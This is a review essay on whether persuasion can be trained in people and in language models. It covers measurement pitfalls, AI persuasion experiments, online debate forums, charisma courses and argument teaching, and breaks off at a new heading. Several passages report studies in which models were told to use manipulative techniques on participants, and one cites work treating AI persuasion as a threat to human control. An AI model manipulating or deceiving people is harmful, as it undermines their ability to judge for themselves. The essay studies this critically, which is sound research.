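# Can persuasion be trained? Evidence from people and from AI systems

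## What counts as being better at persuasion, and how is it measured?

Persuasion is changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication. Canvassers, lawyers, fundraisers and salespeople do it for a living. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of computational research on persuasion, cites estimates that such work makes up nearly a quarter of US economic output. Teachers of rhetoric have offered to make people better at it since antiquity. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now argue a position in written conversation, and developers can train them to persuade. Whether the training of people or models works depends a good deal on what one measures.

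The persuader is the person or model trying to change someone's mind, and the listener is the one they are trying to persuade, even when the whole exchange is in text. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, or by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement. Researchers disagree about whether it counts as persuasion. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) uses the term to cover both manipulation and "rational persuasion", the open use of argument and evidence. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) limits it to giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. The broader definition suits the study of training better, because an average shift in opinion doesn't show whether sound arguments or lies produced it. Many cases are also hard to classify. For example, *AI Persuasion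 as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) groups arguments that are technically true but misleading with outright deception.

### Skill, case, topic and listener

The result of a conversation depends on the persuader's skill, but also on the strength of the case, the topic and the listener's existing view. A canvasser who wins over eight voters in ten may be unusually persuasive, or may have been assigned a street where people were already sympathetic.

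The measured gap between two persuaders can depend heavily on the topic and on listeners' starting views. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), working with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had people and AI models argue for ten British policy stances in text chats with online participants. The AI models' lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the issue. It was 8.7 points among listeners who started out fairly sceptical (the 25th percentile of agreement) and 3.7 points among those at the 75th percentile, who had less room left to move.

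Random assignment of listeners to persuaders deals with most of this, since nobody then gets an easier crowd except by luck. A regression can deal with much of the rest. The one that Hackenburg and colleagues used has, in simplified form, these terms:

final attitude = starting attitude + issue + type of persuader + number of earlier conversations + individual persuader + individual listener

The last two are "random effects", meaning that each persuader and each listener gets a personal offset, which the model pulls towards the average when it is based on little data. The term for type of persuader estimates how far debaters, for example, move listeners compared with a control group, for the same issue and starting view.

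Differences in the strength of the case have to be controlled differently, by giving every persuader the same case to argue. In these experiments, the debaters voted on which stances they could argue best, and every other group of human persuaders then argued those stances too. This isn't possible outside an experiment. *Women, the intellectually humble, and liberals write more persuasive political arguments* points out that in campaigns and everyday exchanges, a persuader's traits are hard to separate from the setting, the relationship and the listener's own biases. The paper's title is also an example of how loosely people use the word "persuasive", since its outcome is how persuasive readers found the arguments, which may differ from how much the arguments changed their views.

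### Ratings, attitudes and behaviour

Studies of persuasion record one or more of three outcomes. Rated performance is a score from a trainer, an audience member or a language model for how persuasive or skilled the persuader seems. To measure attitude change, researchers ask listeners how much they agree with a statement and compare their answers with those of people who heard no argument for it. Behaviour is what listeners do afterwards, such as giving money, signing a petition or turning up for a vaccination.

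Ratings of how persuasive a message seems are easy to collect, and there is some evidence for using them. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and the attitude they reported. But a correlation across individuals does not show whether the message, or persuader, with the higher average rating also has the larger average effect, which is what someone choosing between two of them needs to know. For example, three people might hear message A, rate it 60, 70 and 80, and end with attitudes of 50, 60 and 70. Three others might hear message B, rate it 50, 60 and 70, and end with attitudes of 55, 65 and 75. Ratings and attitudes correlate at about 0.66 across the six people, but A has the higher average rating (70 against 60) and the lower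 average attitude (60 against 65), so someone choosing by ratings would pick the less effective message.

Real messages that people rate as persuasive can also fail to persuade. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* describes pre-tests from early in the COVID-19 pandemic in which participants rated several messages as more persuasive than a control message. But none of the four messages the researchers tested consistently raised intentions to follow health guidelines more than a standard public-health message did. Expertise may not help people judge messages much either. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) summarises a study of 172 campaign messages in which political professionals predicted the effective ones no better than laypeople did. Neither group did much better than chance, according to Cosmos'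 *No-one is good at judging spin*, a magazine account of the same work. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, however, forecasts of how seven messages would perform did correlate with the results, and academics and practitioners forecast more accurately than laypeople, although every group overestimated the effects. On this evidence, I think human judgement has some value but is a poor substitute for measuring how messages affect listeners.

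Training tends to widen the gap. A course teaches visible things, such as a clear structure or a set of techniques, and a judge with the same list in hand will give higher marks to trainees who have learned it. Listeners can admire the performance and keep their opinions. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, saw a version of this without any training. In conversations about public policy, telling a model to use manipulative techniques raised the share of its replies that contained them from 8.8% to 30.3%, yet the two versions of the model did not differ significantly in their effect on beliefs or on willingness to sign a petition. (In conversations about finance and health, the explicit instruction did have an edge on some measures of belief.)

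Language models are also questionable judges of persuasion. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared models' verdicts on online debates with the original posters' own statements about whether a reply had changed their view. Agreement on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.08 and 0.18. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published automated tests of persuasiveness on the same 15 models, and seven different models came first on at least one test. Among the eight tests that gave stable results, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.25. One problem is that scores combine a model's ability to persuade with its willingness to try. On a test that asked for arguments in favour of false claims, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs, and those paragraphs persuaded nobody. When it argued as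 asked, it succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63% across models. Training that only stopped a model from declining would therefore raise its score on such a test without improving its skill.

A change in attitude does not reliably predict a change in behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI models argued for one of eight real petitions. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address and clicked to sign. The effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing correlated at 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, and at 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. Telling a model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways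 to shift attitudes but the least effective way to win signatures. Attitudes moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

However, fifteen data points cannot rule out a true correlation of around 0.5, and the eight strategies differed little in their effect on signing, which leaves little variation for anything to correlate with. A much larger body of evidence also points the other way. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared 22 kinds of message variation across 317 studies and found that their relative effectiveness was very similar whether the outcome was attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Whichever pattern is typical of conversations, a claim that training changes listeners' behaviour needs data on that behaviour.

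### Reading an effect in percentage points

The usual measure of attitude change is the persuasive effect, which is the average attitude of listeners after a persuasive message or conversation minus the average attitude of a control group. Suppose listeners average 58 on a 0–100 scale of agreement after a persuasive conversation, and a control group that chatted about something else averages 50. The effect is 58 − 50 = 8 percentage points (pp). If both groups began at 49, comparing the listeners' attitudes before and after the conversation would overstate the effect as 9 points, because the control group also rose by 1 point without hearing any argument.

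An effect of 8 percentage points is an average. Everyone may have moved by 8 points, or a third of listeners by 24 and the rest not at all, so the figure doesn't show how many changed sides. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked listeners for their view after every message and found something closer to the second pattern. About half barely moved, while the others shifted substantially early on and then moved part of the way back.

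If training lifts a persuader's effect from 6 to 9 percentage points (pp), the persuader has become 50% more persuasive, or has gained 3 points on a 100-point scale. Both descriptions are correct, but the first sounds much bigger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar increase for a small model, from about 6 pp to about 9 pp, in experiments with 76,977 participants. It also describes an effect of 10.60 pp as 27% more persuasive than one of 8.34 pp, a difference of 2.26 points. A relative figure means little without its baseline, since a trainee who goes from 1 pp to 2 pp has doubled their effect. Simon compares a shift of about 10 points to going from mildly opposed to beer to lukewarm about it, while still preferring wine.

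The meaning of a percentage point also depends on the outcome measured. In the petition experiments, an effect of 19.7 pp meant that roughly 20 more people in every hundred signed. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' donation experiment, 1 pp meant one extra penny per listener out of a £1 bonus. Control groups differ as well. Most of the experiments above used a neutral chat, but the control group in the DeepMind study read cards that favoured one side. Its results therefore show a model's advantage over one-sided written material and cannot be compared directly with the others.

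### How developers make and train a language model

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which determine what text it produces next. Developers first set the weights by having the model predict text across a very large body of writing. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that after this stage a model continues passages but does not follow instructions. All later training, including training for conversation, is called post-training. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged and puts instructions, such as an order to use facts and evidence, into the text that the model reads before it replies.

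In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate chosen examples, which for persuasion might be transcripts of conversations that moved people. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses and adjusts the model's weights to favour the better one of each pair. A reward model is a separate model that predicts how good a response will be, here how far it will move the listener. Developers can use it to pick the most promising of several candidate replies (best-of-k selection) without changing the persuader's weights. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates responses and an algorithm adjusts its weights towards those that earn more reward, which can come from a reward model or a simulated listener. Developers often combine methods, and *WildTrace* (2026) lists SFT, preference optimisation and RL as the typical ingredients of a current recipe. The choice of outcome matters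 as much here as it does in a classroom, because a reward model built on judges' ratings pushes a persuader towards whatever impresses judges.

### What would show that persuasion is trainable

Testing whether training improves persuasion first requires random assignment to training. People who sign up for a persuasion course, or who stay in a job that demands persuasion, probably differ from those who do not, so comparing the two groups cannot separate the effect of the training or job from those existing differences. A fair trial randomly selects which applicants take the course first and which wait. It also needs enough persuaders, because a thousand conversations held by forty trainees still test the training on only forty people. The comparison is cleaner with models because researchers can copy a model, train only one copy, and randomly assign listeners to the two.

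The trial also has to measure outcomes in listeners. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave 43 elite debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see how far each of their past conversations had shifted the listener. Afterwards the debaters put 54% more checkable claims into each conversation, and on that measure alone the coaching would have looked like a success. But their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the true gain may have been nil or large enough to be worthwhile.

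Those debaters argued the same issues before and after, so it is unclear whether any gain would have carried over to new topics and new listeners. That is a separate and demanding test. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed meta-analyses of message design choices and found that the typical difference between options was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10. The option that did better on average did not reliably do better in the next case. A trainee who has learned a technique, or a good stock of arguments about one policy, may have little to use when arguing about another.

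The last test is retention, meaning that trained persuaders still do better weeks or months later. This is easily confused with how long listeners stay persuaded. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed listeners again after five to ten months, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, but that drop does not measure the persuaders' skill. A model keeps its weights until someone alters them, so it passes the retention test almost automatically. People forget and return to old habits, which a trial cannot detect if it tests trainees only on the last day of the course.

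## Do some people persuade better than others, and does experience alone improve them?

People differ in how persuasively they argue even without training. The size of those differences matters when judging a course in persuasion. The effect of ordinary practice also matters, because a course has to improve people more than the practice they would have had anyway.

### What marks the better persuaders

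In Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive?* (2025), Naunov, Ryan and Rueda-Cañón gave more than 400 ordinary citizens an incentive to write arguments that would persuade someone who disagreed with them about immigration, climate or transgender rights. More than 3,000 readers stated their own view on a 0–10 scale before and after reading a randomly chosen argument against it. About 30% of the attempts succeeded and about 11% backfired, but the researchers could not distinguish the backfires from measurement error. If random error pushes as many answers up as down, about 11% of the attempts may also have seemed to succeed only because of error, which would leave about one attempt in five with a real effect.

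The writers who did best could see the issue through the other person's eyes, told personal stories and pointed to common ground. Those who stressed their own political knowledge and engagement did worst, and bombarding people with facts did not work either. In the experiments on AI models, by contrast, supplying facts was among the best ways to shift attitudes. One possible reason is that a chatbot can choose facts that answer the person's last objection, while a fixed paragraph cannot. The writing styles may also not have caused the difference in results, since the writers chose their own.

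Evidence from a very different setting supports the same conclusion. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, a poster explains an opinion and other users, called challengers, try to change it. If a reply succeeds, the poster awards its writer a "delta", which makes the forum a rare public record of people saying they have changed their minds. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, had language models forecast, halfway through each discussion, whether the poster would acknowledge a change of view. They then tested whether accounting for ten rhetorical strategies improved the forecast. Concessions and empathy were associated with more changes of view, while frontal refutation, attacks on credibility and changing the subject were associated with fewer. However, challengers may find it easier to be gracious to a poster who is already wavering, so the poster's existing openness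 could explain some of the association.

Other work has measured only how persuasive people seem. In *Women, the intellectually humble, and liberals write more persuasive political arguments*, nearly 600 Democrats and Republicans each wrote one argument on a topic of their choice, and readers rated arguments for strength, validity and how satisfying they were. The traits in the title had small effects. For example, women's arguments scored about 0.09 standard deviations higher than men's, with other characteristics held constant. The intended audience had a larger effect. Arguments aimed at the other party scored 0.38 standard deviations lower than those aimed at an average American.

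Sharing a listener's age, gender or race did not make persuaders more effective in eight conversation experiments with 6,139 people, summarised in PoliSciData's *Shared Demographics Don’t Boost Persuasion in Political Conversations*. Campaigners often expect such matches to help.

Readers in the ratings study largely agreed on which arguments were better, but each writer supplied only one, so a high score could reflect a lucky choice of topic or an unusually good day. The ability that matters for training is persuading better consistently, across different listeners and subjects. Measuring it requires repeated attempts by the same people, which online debating sites have recorded in large numbers.

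### Do debaters get better with time?

In *Measuring Online Debaters' Persuasive Skill from Text over Time*, Luu, Tan and Smith (2019) studied Debate.org, where two users argued in writing over several rounds and other users voted. Most voters sided with the debater they already agreed with, so the researchers counted only votes from people who had disagreed with a debater beforehand but still found that debater more convincing. The debater with more of these votes counted as the winner. This test is stricter than an ordinary rating, but a voter can find the other side more convincing without changing sides.

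They rated the debaters with Elo, a system devised for chess, in which the chance of winning depends on the gap between two ratings:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A debater rated 1900 has about a 36% chance of beating one rated 2000. After each debate, the winner gains 32 × (1 − the winner's estimated chance of winning) points and the loser loses the same number, so a surprising result changes the ratings more.

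A debater's rating can rise without any improvement in skill, because ratings become more accurate as results come in. Luu and colleagues therefore treated each user's final rating as their true skill throughout their career. They then counted upsets, debates in which the winner's estimated chance of winning had been below 45%. If skill never changed, upsets should be as common early in a user's career as late. Among users with at least ten debates, upsets became rarer, with a clear difference between the first and last fifths of their careers. The researchers took this as suggestive evidence of improvement. That caution seems right, because an Elo rating gives recent results more weight than old ones, so a final rating will tend to fit a user's last debates better than the first ones even if the user learned nothing.

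Over time, the top 100 debaters also wrote at greater length, linked to more sources, used more emotional words and more often combined cautious phrasing with the most partisan words in the debate. The bottom 100 did not improve on any of these measures. However, Luu and colleagues picked the two groups with a model that scored users on these same features and gave the most weight to their latest debates. Users whose writing changed in ways that raised their scores were therefore more likely to end up in the top 100.

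*Analyzing Persuasion Strategies of Debaters on Social Media* (Wiegmann, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2022) measured the persuasiveness of ChangeMyView users as the share of their direct replies to posts that earned a delta. Of 13,254 users with at least ten such replies, 80% had never earned a delta. Among the rest, users with a success rate under 5% almost doubled it over their time on the forum, while those at 5% or more stayed about level. How long a user had been active did not correlate with persuasiveness (−0.03).

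Wiegmann and colleagues also found that the gap between one delta and the next shrank, steeply up to the fifth and slightly up to about the fifteenth, and inferred that debaters learn to repeat what worked. A simpler explanation is that only users who earned fifteen deltas can contribute to the fifteenth gap, and they were probably better than average from the start. The researchers also measured each gap as a fraction of all the user's comments, and someone with many deltas necessarily has small gaps on that scale.

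Manzoor (2020), in *Equitable Persuasion in Incentivized Deliberation*, compared each ChangeMyView user only with themselves, across 947,181 debates. The number of opinions a user had challenged before had almost no relation to success. A thousand earlier attempts were associated with a difference of about a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of earning a delta, which could easily be noise. But the analysis assumed that every extra attempt has the same effect. If people learn only in their first ten or twenty debates, a straight line fitted through users with hundreds of debates would mostly miss it. The evidence from ChangeMyView is compatible with some early learning but gives little reason to expect steady improvement.

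### Other reasons a record might improve

If debaters in their fifth year on a site do better on average than those in their first, the simplest explanation is that the weaker ones have left. More than half of the 143,891 challengers in Manzoor's data entered only one debate. On Debate.org, just 1,284 of 42,424 users met Luu and colleagues' requirement of five completed debates with a clear winner. All of these researchers followed the same people over time, which keeps the loss of weaker debaters from looking like improvement. But people who find themselves improving may still stay, while those who don't improve give up.

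Reputation is a second source of apparent skill, because ChangeMyView shows each user's delta total beside their name. *Influence via Ethos* (2020) estimated that ten more reputation points raise the chance of persuading someone by 31% over the platform average of about 3.5%, or roughly one percentage point, separately from the quality of the argument. The method relies on the order of replies in past debates. Posters give less attention to late replies, so users who tended to reply early built up more reputation than similar users who replied late. The estimate would be wrong if users who tend to reply early also persuade better for some other reason.

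*Status Biases in Deliberation Online* (Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery, 2022) avoids that assumption with an experiment that hid the delta totals of a random half of 19,965 ChangeMyView users for about ten weeks. Among users with at least 40 deltas, hiding the total cut the average success rate by 2.3 percentage points, or 41%, so part of their apparent skill came from having the total displayed. Among users with 10 to 39 deltas, hiding it raised the success rate by 1.2 points, or 84%, apparently because posters regarded a middling total as a bad sign. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, because the two groups contained only 229 and 844 people and the researchers drew the boundaries after seeing where the effect changed direction. Across all users, hiding the totals made no detectable difference.

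The counts from this experiment also suggest how modest the differences between successful debaters are. Users who began it with between one and nine deltas changed the poster's view in about 5.8% of the posts they challenged. Users with 100 or more, some of them still displaying that total, managed about 6.9%. A long list of past successes on ChangeMyView seems to reflect a great many attempts more than an unusual ability to win any one of them. (None of these users had a total of zero, so the comparison leaves out the large majority who never persuade anyone.)

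Debaters can also improve their results by choosing which debates to join. On Debate.org, one user opened a debate and another chose to accept it, and the user who accepted won nearly 59% of the time. Some users attribute this to having the last word, and others to being able to pick a weak opponent. A rating system corrects for opponents' past results, but not for an opponent's indefensible position in the current debate. A regular on ChangeMyView may likewise learn to recognise posters who are ready to change their minds. This skill is useful to a canvasser or a salesperson, but it would not help anyone persuade a listener they had not chosen. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Modeling the Factors of User Success in Online Debate*, predicted success on Debate.org best when they combined the debaters' language with their social interactions on the site, which also suggests that debaters' records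 reflect more than skill at arguing.

### Nine listeners in a row

A laboratory experiment can rule out most of these alternatives. In *The influence of influence*, Chesney, Chuah and colleagues (2016) put 216 students in groups of 18, each with nine persuaders and nine listeners. In each round, the persuader saw two images and answered a question about them, such as which contained more black. The listener saw only the question. After 90 seconds of anonymous text chat, the listener answered and decided how many of 100 tokens to stake on being right. Persuaders whose answers were correct earned more when listeners staked more. Each persuader met all nine listeners in the group once, so nobody could choose an easy listener, build a reputation or drop out.

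The researchers measured influence by comparing each listener's stake with what the same listener had staked on similar questions without any chat. A persuader's influence in one round mostly did not predict their influence in later rounds. Of the 36 relationships tested, three were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and one of those three was negative. The most consistent predictor of influence was how persuadable listeners said they were.

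Nine attempts in quick succession produced no sign that early success led to later success. This also suggests that the students did not differ greatly in stable ability, because if some had been much better persuaders than others, early influence would have predicted later influence. However, the estimates are too imprecise to exclude a modest relationship, and 90 seconds of chat about a picture leaves little room for eloquence. Chesney and colleagues also did not test whether the whole group improved between the first round and the ninth.

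The students did not learn how their attempts had gone until all nine rounds were over. The researchers suggested repeating the experiment but telling students their results after every round, and expected that persuaders would then learn from their successes.

### Why experience may teach so little

Most persuaders outside the laboratory are in a similar position. They lack outcome feedback, which is information about how much they persuaded the listener. A canvasser, for example, never finds out how the person at the door voted. Fundraisers and salespeople are better off, because they can see whether the money arrives. But they don't see what the same listener would have done after a different pitch, or after none, so they may credit a pitch for a donation that would have come anyway.

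Chance also makes it harder to learn which approaches work. Suppose a ChangeMyView user tries two approaches 50 times each, and one succeeds 3.5% of the time and the other 7%. The user should expect the better approach to earn only about two more deltas than the worse one, and more than a quarter of the time the worse one will do at least as well. Deltas are unusually clear feedback compared with what people get in everyday persuasion, but they would still mislead this user quite often.

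If experience teaches people what works, experienced professionals should be able to recognise an effective message. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, the study of 172 campaign messages mentioned earlier. The messages covered 21 issues and came from real campaign material such as voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. To measure their effects, the researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to read messages on three issues or none, and compared their opinions afterwards. They then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict how well the messages had worked. According to Yale University, 91% of the practitioners said they were directly involved in developing messages.

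Neither group did much better than chance, and the practitioners' only real advantage was that they overestimated the size of the effects less. The most experienced practitioners did no better than the rest, and neither did those who considered themselves experts on the issue. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that years of campaigning teach people which arguments work.

This finding has two limits. First, campaigners had thought all the messages worth using, and telling good messages apart is harder than telling good from terrible. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed tests of 617 campaign advertisements on more than 500,000 people and also found it difficult to predict which would persuade. Second, predicting a message's average effect is a different task from holding a conversation, in which a persuader can watch the listener's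 reactions and adjust.

Professionals have shown better judgement in other cases. In *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive forecasting interventions*, practitioners identified more of the interventions that worked than academics did and were better at predicting the most successful ones, while academics were better at identifying the failures. Practitioners also made better forecasts than laypeople about mask-wearing messages. People in some fields probably learn something from experience, and what they learn may depend on how often they see results.

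Before an election, the group Working America ran field experiments to find out which voters its canvassers could persuade. Kalla and Broockman report in *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* that, in one state, using those results to choose whom to visit produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than relying on polling, past experience and intuition. The gain came from choosing voters who were easier to persuade, so it does not show that the canvassers became more persuasive.

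A lack of feedback could therefore plausibly explain why experience has a weak effect, but this is unproven. The elite debaters showed only an uncertain gain after eight hours of coaching that included such feedback. They may have needed more of it, or there may be less to learn than people suppose.

None of these studies randomly assigned training or experience. The ChangeMyView experiment randomised whether posters could see a user's status, and Chesney and colleagues gave every persuader the same nine attempts. In the other studies, people decided whether to start debating and when to stop. If those who continued did not improve, that does not show that persuasion can't be taught, and any improvement could have had causes other than practice.

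## Can argument, rhetoric and charisma be taught?

Aristotle thought that rhetoric could be taught. He wrote in the *Rhetoric* that some people persuade well out of habit, and that anyone can begin to develop a method by studying why they succeed. In Plato's *Gorgias*, by contrast, Socrates dismisses rhetoric as a knack that comes from experience.

Modern researchers have often tested the question by judging trainees' own speeches and essays, not by measuring changes in their listeners.

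### Twelve tactics for seeming charismatic

The sociologist Max Weber described charisma as a gift "not accessible to everybody". Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti (2011), in *Can Charisma Be Taught?*, tried to teach it as twelve tactics. Nine are verbal: metaphors, stories, contrasts, lists, rhetorical questions, expressions of moral conviction, statements of what the group feels, high goals, and confidence that the group can reach them. The other three are gestures, facial expressions and an animated voice.

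Their first experiment involved 34 middle managers at a large Swiss company, all of them volunteers. The researchers randomly chose half to take the course and half to wait. The course began with a five-hour workshop, where managers watched film scenes, prepared short speeches in pairs and discussed how well the speakers had used the tactics. Each manager then read a report on how colleagues saw them, wrote a plan to improve and went through it with the trainer for about an hour. Including practice over the next three months, the course took at least 30 hours.

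About ten bosses, peers and subordinates rated each manager's charisma a month before the workshop and three months after it. The researchers did not tell these colleagues about the training and asked the managers not to mention it. On a scale from 0 to 4, ratings of the trained managers rose from 2.46 to 2.99, and ratings of the untrained managers rose from 2.49 to 2.88.

The untrained group's ratings therefore rose about three-quarters as much as the trained group's. Antonakis and colleagues suspect that the untrained managers behaved differently because they knew their colleagues would rate them again. The answer scale also changed between the two rounds, which could have raised both groups' ratings. Subtracting the untrained group's rise leaves about 0.14 points for the course itself. The researchers report this as d = 0.47, where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations.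 A gain of 0.14 points on a four-point range amounts to nearly half a standard deviation because the managers' average ratings were close together to begin with.

One item in the later questionnaire comes close to measuring persuasion: it asked whether the manager could easily influence others. Trained managers scored 0.21 points higher on a scale from 0 to 8, a difference that could easily be chance. The course did detectably affect how competent and likeable colleagues found the managers as leaders. In a further analysis, the researchers concluded that charisma raises perceived influence, but this result rests mostly on how charismatic the managers had seemed before the course, which the researchers had not randomised.

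The second experiment had no control group. The researchers filmed 41 MBA students giving a four-minute speech that explained a painful decision to their staff. They then taught the students the tactics in 20 hours of classes and filmed them giving the same speech again. The students used about three of the twelve tactics appropriately in the first speech and about six in the second.

People may improve simply because they are giving a speech for the second time. To allow for this, the researchers also measured communication skills they had not taught, such as clear pronunciation and a suitable tempo. Those skills improved too, and adjusting for them cut the estimated effect on the tactics from 0.57 to 0.35 in standardised units (the researchers convert 0.35 to d = 0.75). One coder scored all the speeches from before the course and another scored all those from after it, a flaw the adjustment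 can't fix. The two had agreed fairly well on six practice speeches, but if the second was slightly more generous, the higher scores would look like learning.

Antonakis and colleagues average the results of the two experiments and report an effect of d = 0.62 on ratings of charisma. But the figure for the MBA students is based on how many of the taught tactics they used in their speeches. Unsurprisingly, people who spend weeks learning to use metaphors and rhetorical questions then use more of them. Another 135 students, who did not know that some speeches came after a course, gave higher ratings to speeches with more tactics, so the tactics probably do impress people. Nobody asked these students whether a speech had made them more willing to accept the painful decision.

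### Does seeming charismatic persuade anyone?

A later replication by Klüser and colleagues (2026) had a similar result. FORRT's *Can Charisma Be Taught?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists it as mixed. Leaders again used more of the tactics after training, and followers generally thought better of leaders who used them, but the expected relationship did not appear for every outcome.

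Much shorter training can also change how charismatic people look. In *The Charismulator*, Shavit, Katz-Navon and Delegach (2025) randomly assigned 121 Hebrew speakers to one of two 45-minute courses in a virtual-reality headset. One course taught gestures, facial expressions and tone of voice. The other taught kickboxing, to control for the effects of moving and practising in a virtual hall. Before and after the course, everyone gave the same two-minute talk recommending an experience they had enjoyed. Online raters scored clips of the talks for charisma on a 100-point scale.

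Average scores rose by about 7 points after the charisma course and fell by about 2 after the kickboxing. That is a gap of 9 points, but the charisma group happened to start about 4 points lower, and by the end it was only about 5 points ahead. The true effect of the course probably lies somewhere between those two figures. (The researchers filmed the second talk straight after the training, so nobody knows how long the gain lasted.)

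Shavit and colleagues chose raters who did not speak Hebrew, a sensible way to ensure that only body language and voice could affect the scores. It also means that people can gain several points of charisma even when their audience does not understand what they are recommending.

Listeners who do understand the words may not find a charismatic speaker more convincing. In *The effect of charismatic leaders on followers' memory, error detection, persuasion* (Engelbert, van Elk and colleagues, 2022), trained actors delivered factual messages in either a charismatic or a neutral style. Among 140 participants, the charismatic style did not make the messages detectably more persuasive or lead people to act more generously. In a separate experiment with 100 participants, people who had watched the charismatic version recognised fewer of the messages afterwards. With only about 70 people hearing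 each style, the persuasion experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than half a standard deviation, and half a standard deviation is a large effect in persuasion research.

Charismatic speeches seem to affect behaviour in some settings. *Effects of charismatic leadership and rewards on individual performance* (2020) describes two attempts to repeat a field experiment in which a charismatic speech had made people work harder on a task for a charity. The first, with 118 participants and a filmed speech, found no effect. For the second, the researchers recruited 274 participants and made sure they shared a culture with the people the charity helped, and this time they found an effect. Since both things changed at once, the first attempt may have failed because it was too small or because the speaker appealed to values the listeners didn't hold. Neither attempt involved training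 anyone to give the speech.

### Teaching people to argue

Most research on teaching argument has taken place in schools, where the usual test is an essay. *Writing Next* (Graham and Perin, 2007), a meta-analysis of writing instruction for pupils aged roughly 9 to 18, found that teaching explicit strategies for planning, revising and editing improved the quality of writing by an average of 0.82 standard deviations, a large effect for a teaching method. But the analysis covered writing of all kinds, including stories, so this average doesn't show whether pupils got better at arguing.

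*Effects of the Triple Q Intervention on Argument Writing* tests more directly whether argument can be taught. Over three units of 15 days each, pupils aged about 11 to 13 read and discussed texts that took different positions on a policy question. They examined what made the arguments good or bad, commented on each other's arguments, and drafted and revised their own. The study covered 494 pupils in 27 classes, 12 of which followed the programme. Those classes improved by 0.44 standard deviations more than the others on a test of "far transfer", a task quite unlike the ones they had practised. The comparison assumes that both groups of classes would have improved at the same rate without the programme, which is a substantial assumption with so few classes.

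Helping pupils to argue while they work together on computers has a similar average effect. Clearing House Unterricht (2023), a German university service that summarises education research, describes a 2014 meta-analysis in which such support improved argumentation skills by d = 0.39. The studies measured different things. Some tested what pupils knew about good arguments, some counted elements such as claims and justifications in their discussions, and others judged whether what they said was plausible and correct. A pupil could do well on the first kind of test without arguing with anyone, and none of the three involves a listener's opinion.

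In *Dialogic Argumentation as a Vehicle for Developing Young Adolescents' Thinking*, Kuhn and Crowell (2011) tested their idea that pupils might learn to write arguments better by conversing than by writing. Over several years, two cohorts of young adolescents argued about social issues in typed conversations, while comparison groups practised writing essays. When everyone wrote essays on new topics, the pupils who had practised by conversing produced better arguments.

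Kuhn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Argue?*, is that conversation has a purpose in real life and children have done it from an early age. An opponent also gives a writer someone to answer. The researchers followed matched comparison groups over the same period, so growing older does not fully explain the pupils' advantage, although differences between classes or teachers could have contributed.

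In *Developing argumentation skills for democratic citizenship*, Iordanou, Fotiou and Zembylas (2026) tested whether this kind of practice helps with a subject that pupils feel strongly about. They worked with 112 pupils aged 11 and 12 in Cyprus. Some classes spent eight 40-minute sessions arguing about undocumented immigrants in the United States, and others about whether healthy people should drink soft drinks. The researchers then looked at essays on a far more sensitive question, whether Turkish settlers in northern Cyprus should go on living in houses that had belonged to Greek Cypriots. Both groups used more evidence than before, offered more counterarguments and dealt more often with both sides.

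Encouragingly, arguing about soft drinks may have helped pupils with a question as painful as this one, but the design allows other explanations. Every class received some version of the training. Without an untrained group for comparison, we can't tell how much pupils would have improved just by writing a second essay. All the classes also spent a ninth session discussing the settlers, which may account for some of the improvement.

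Together, these studies give fairly good evidence that pupils can learn to construct better arguments and apply what they learned to new topics. It is less clear whether they became more persuasive. Considering the other side may well make writing more persuasive, as it seemed to in Naunov and colleagues' experiment, but essay markers may also reward displays of knowledge that do not persuade readers.

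### Debate programmes and classroom contests

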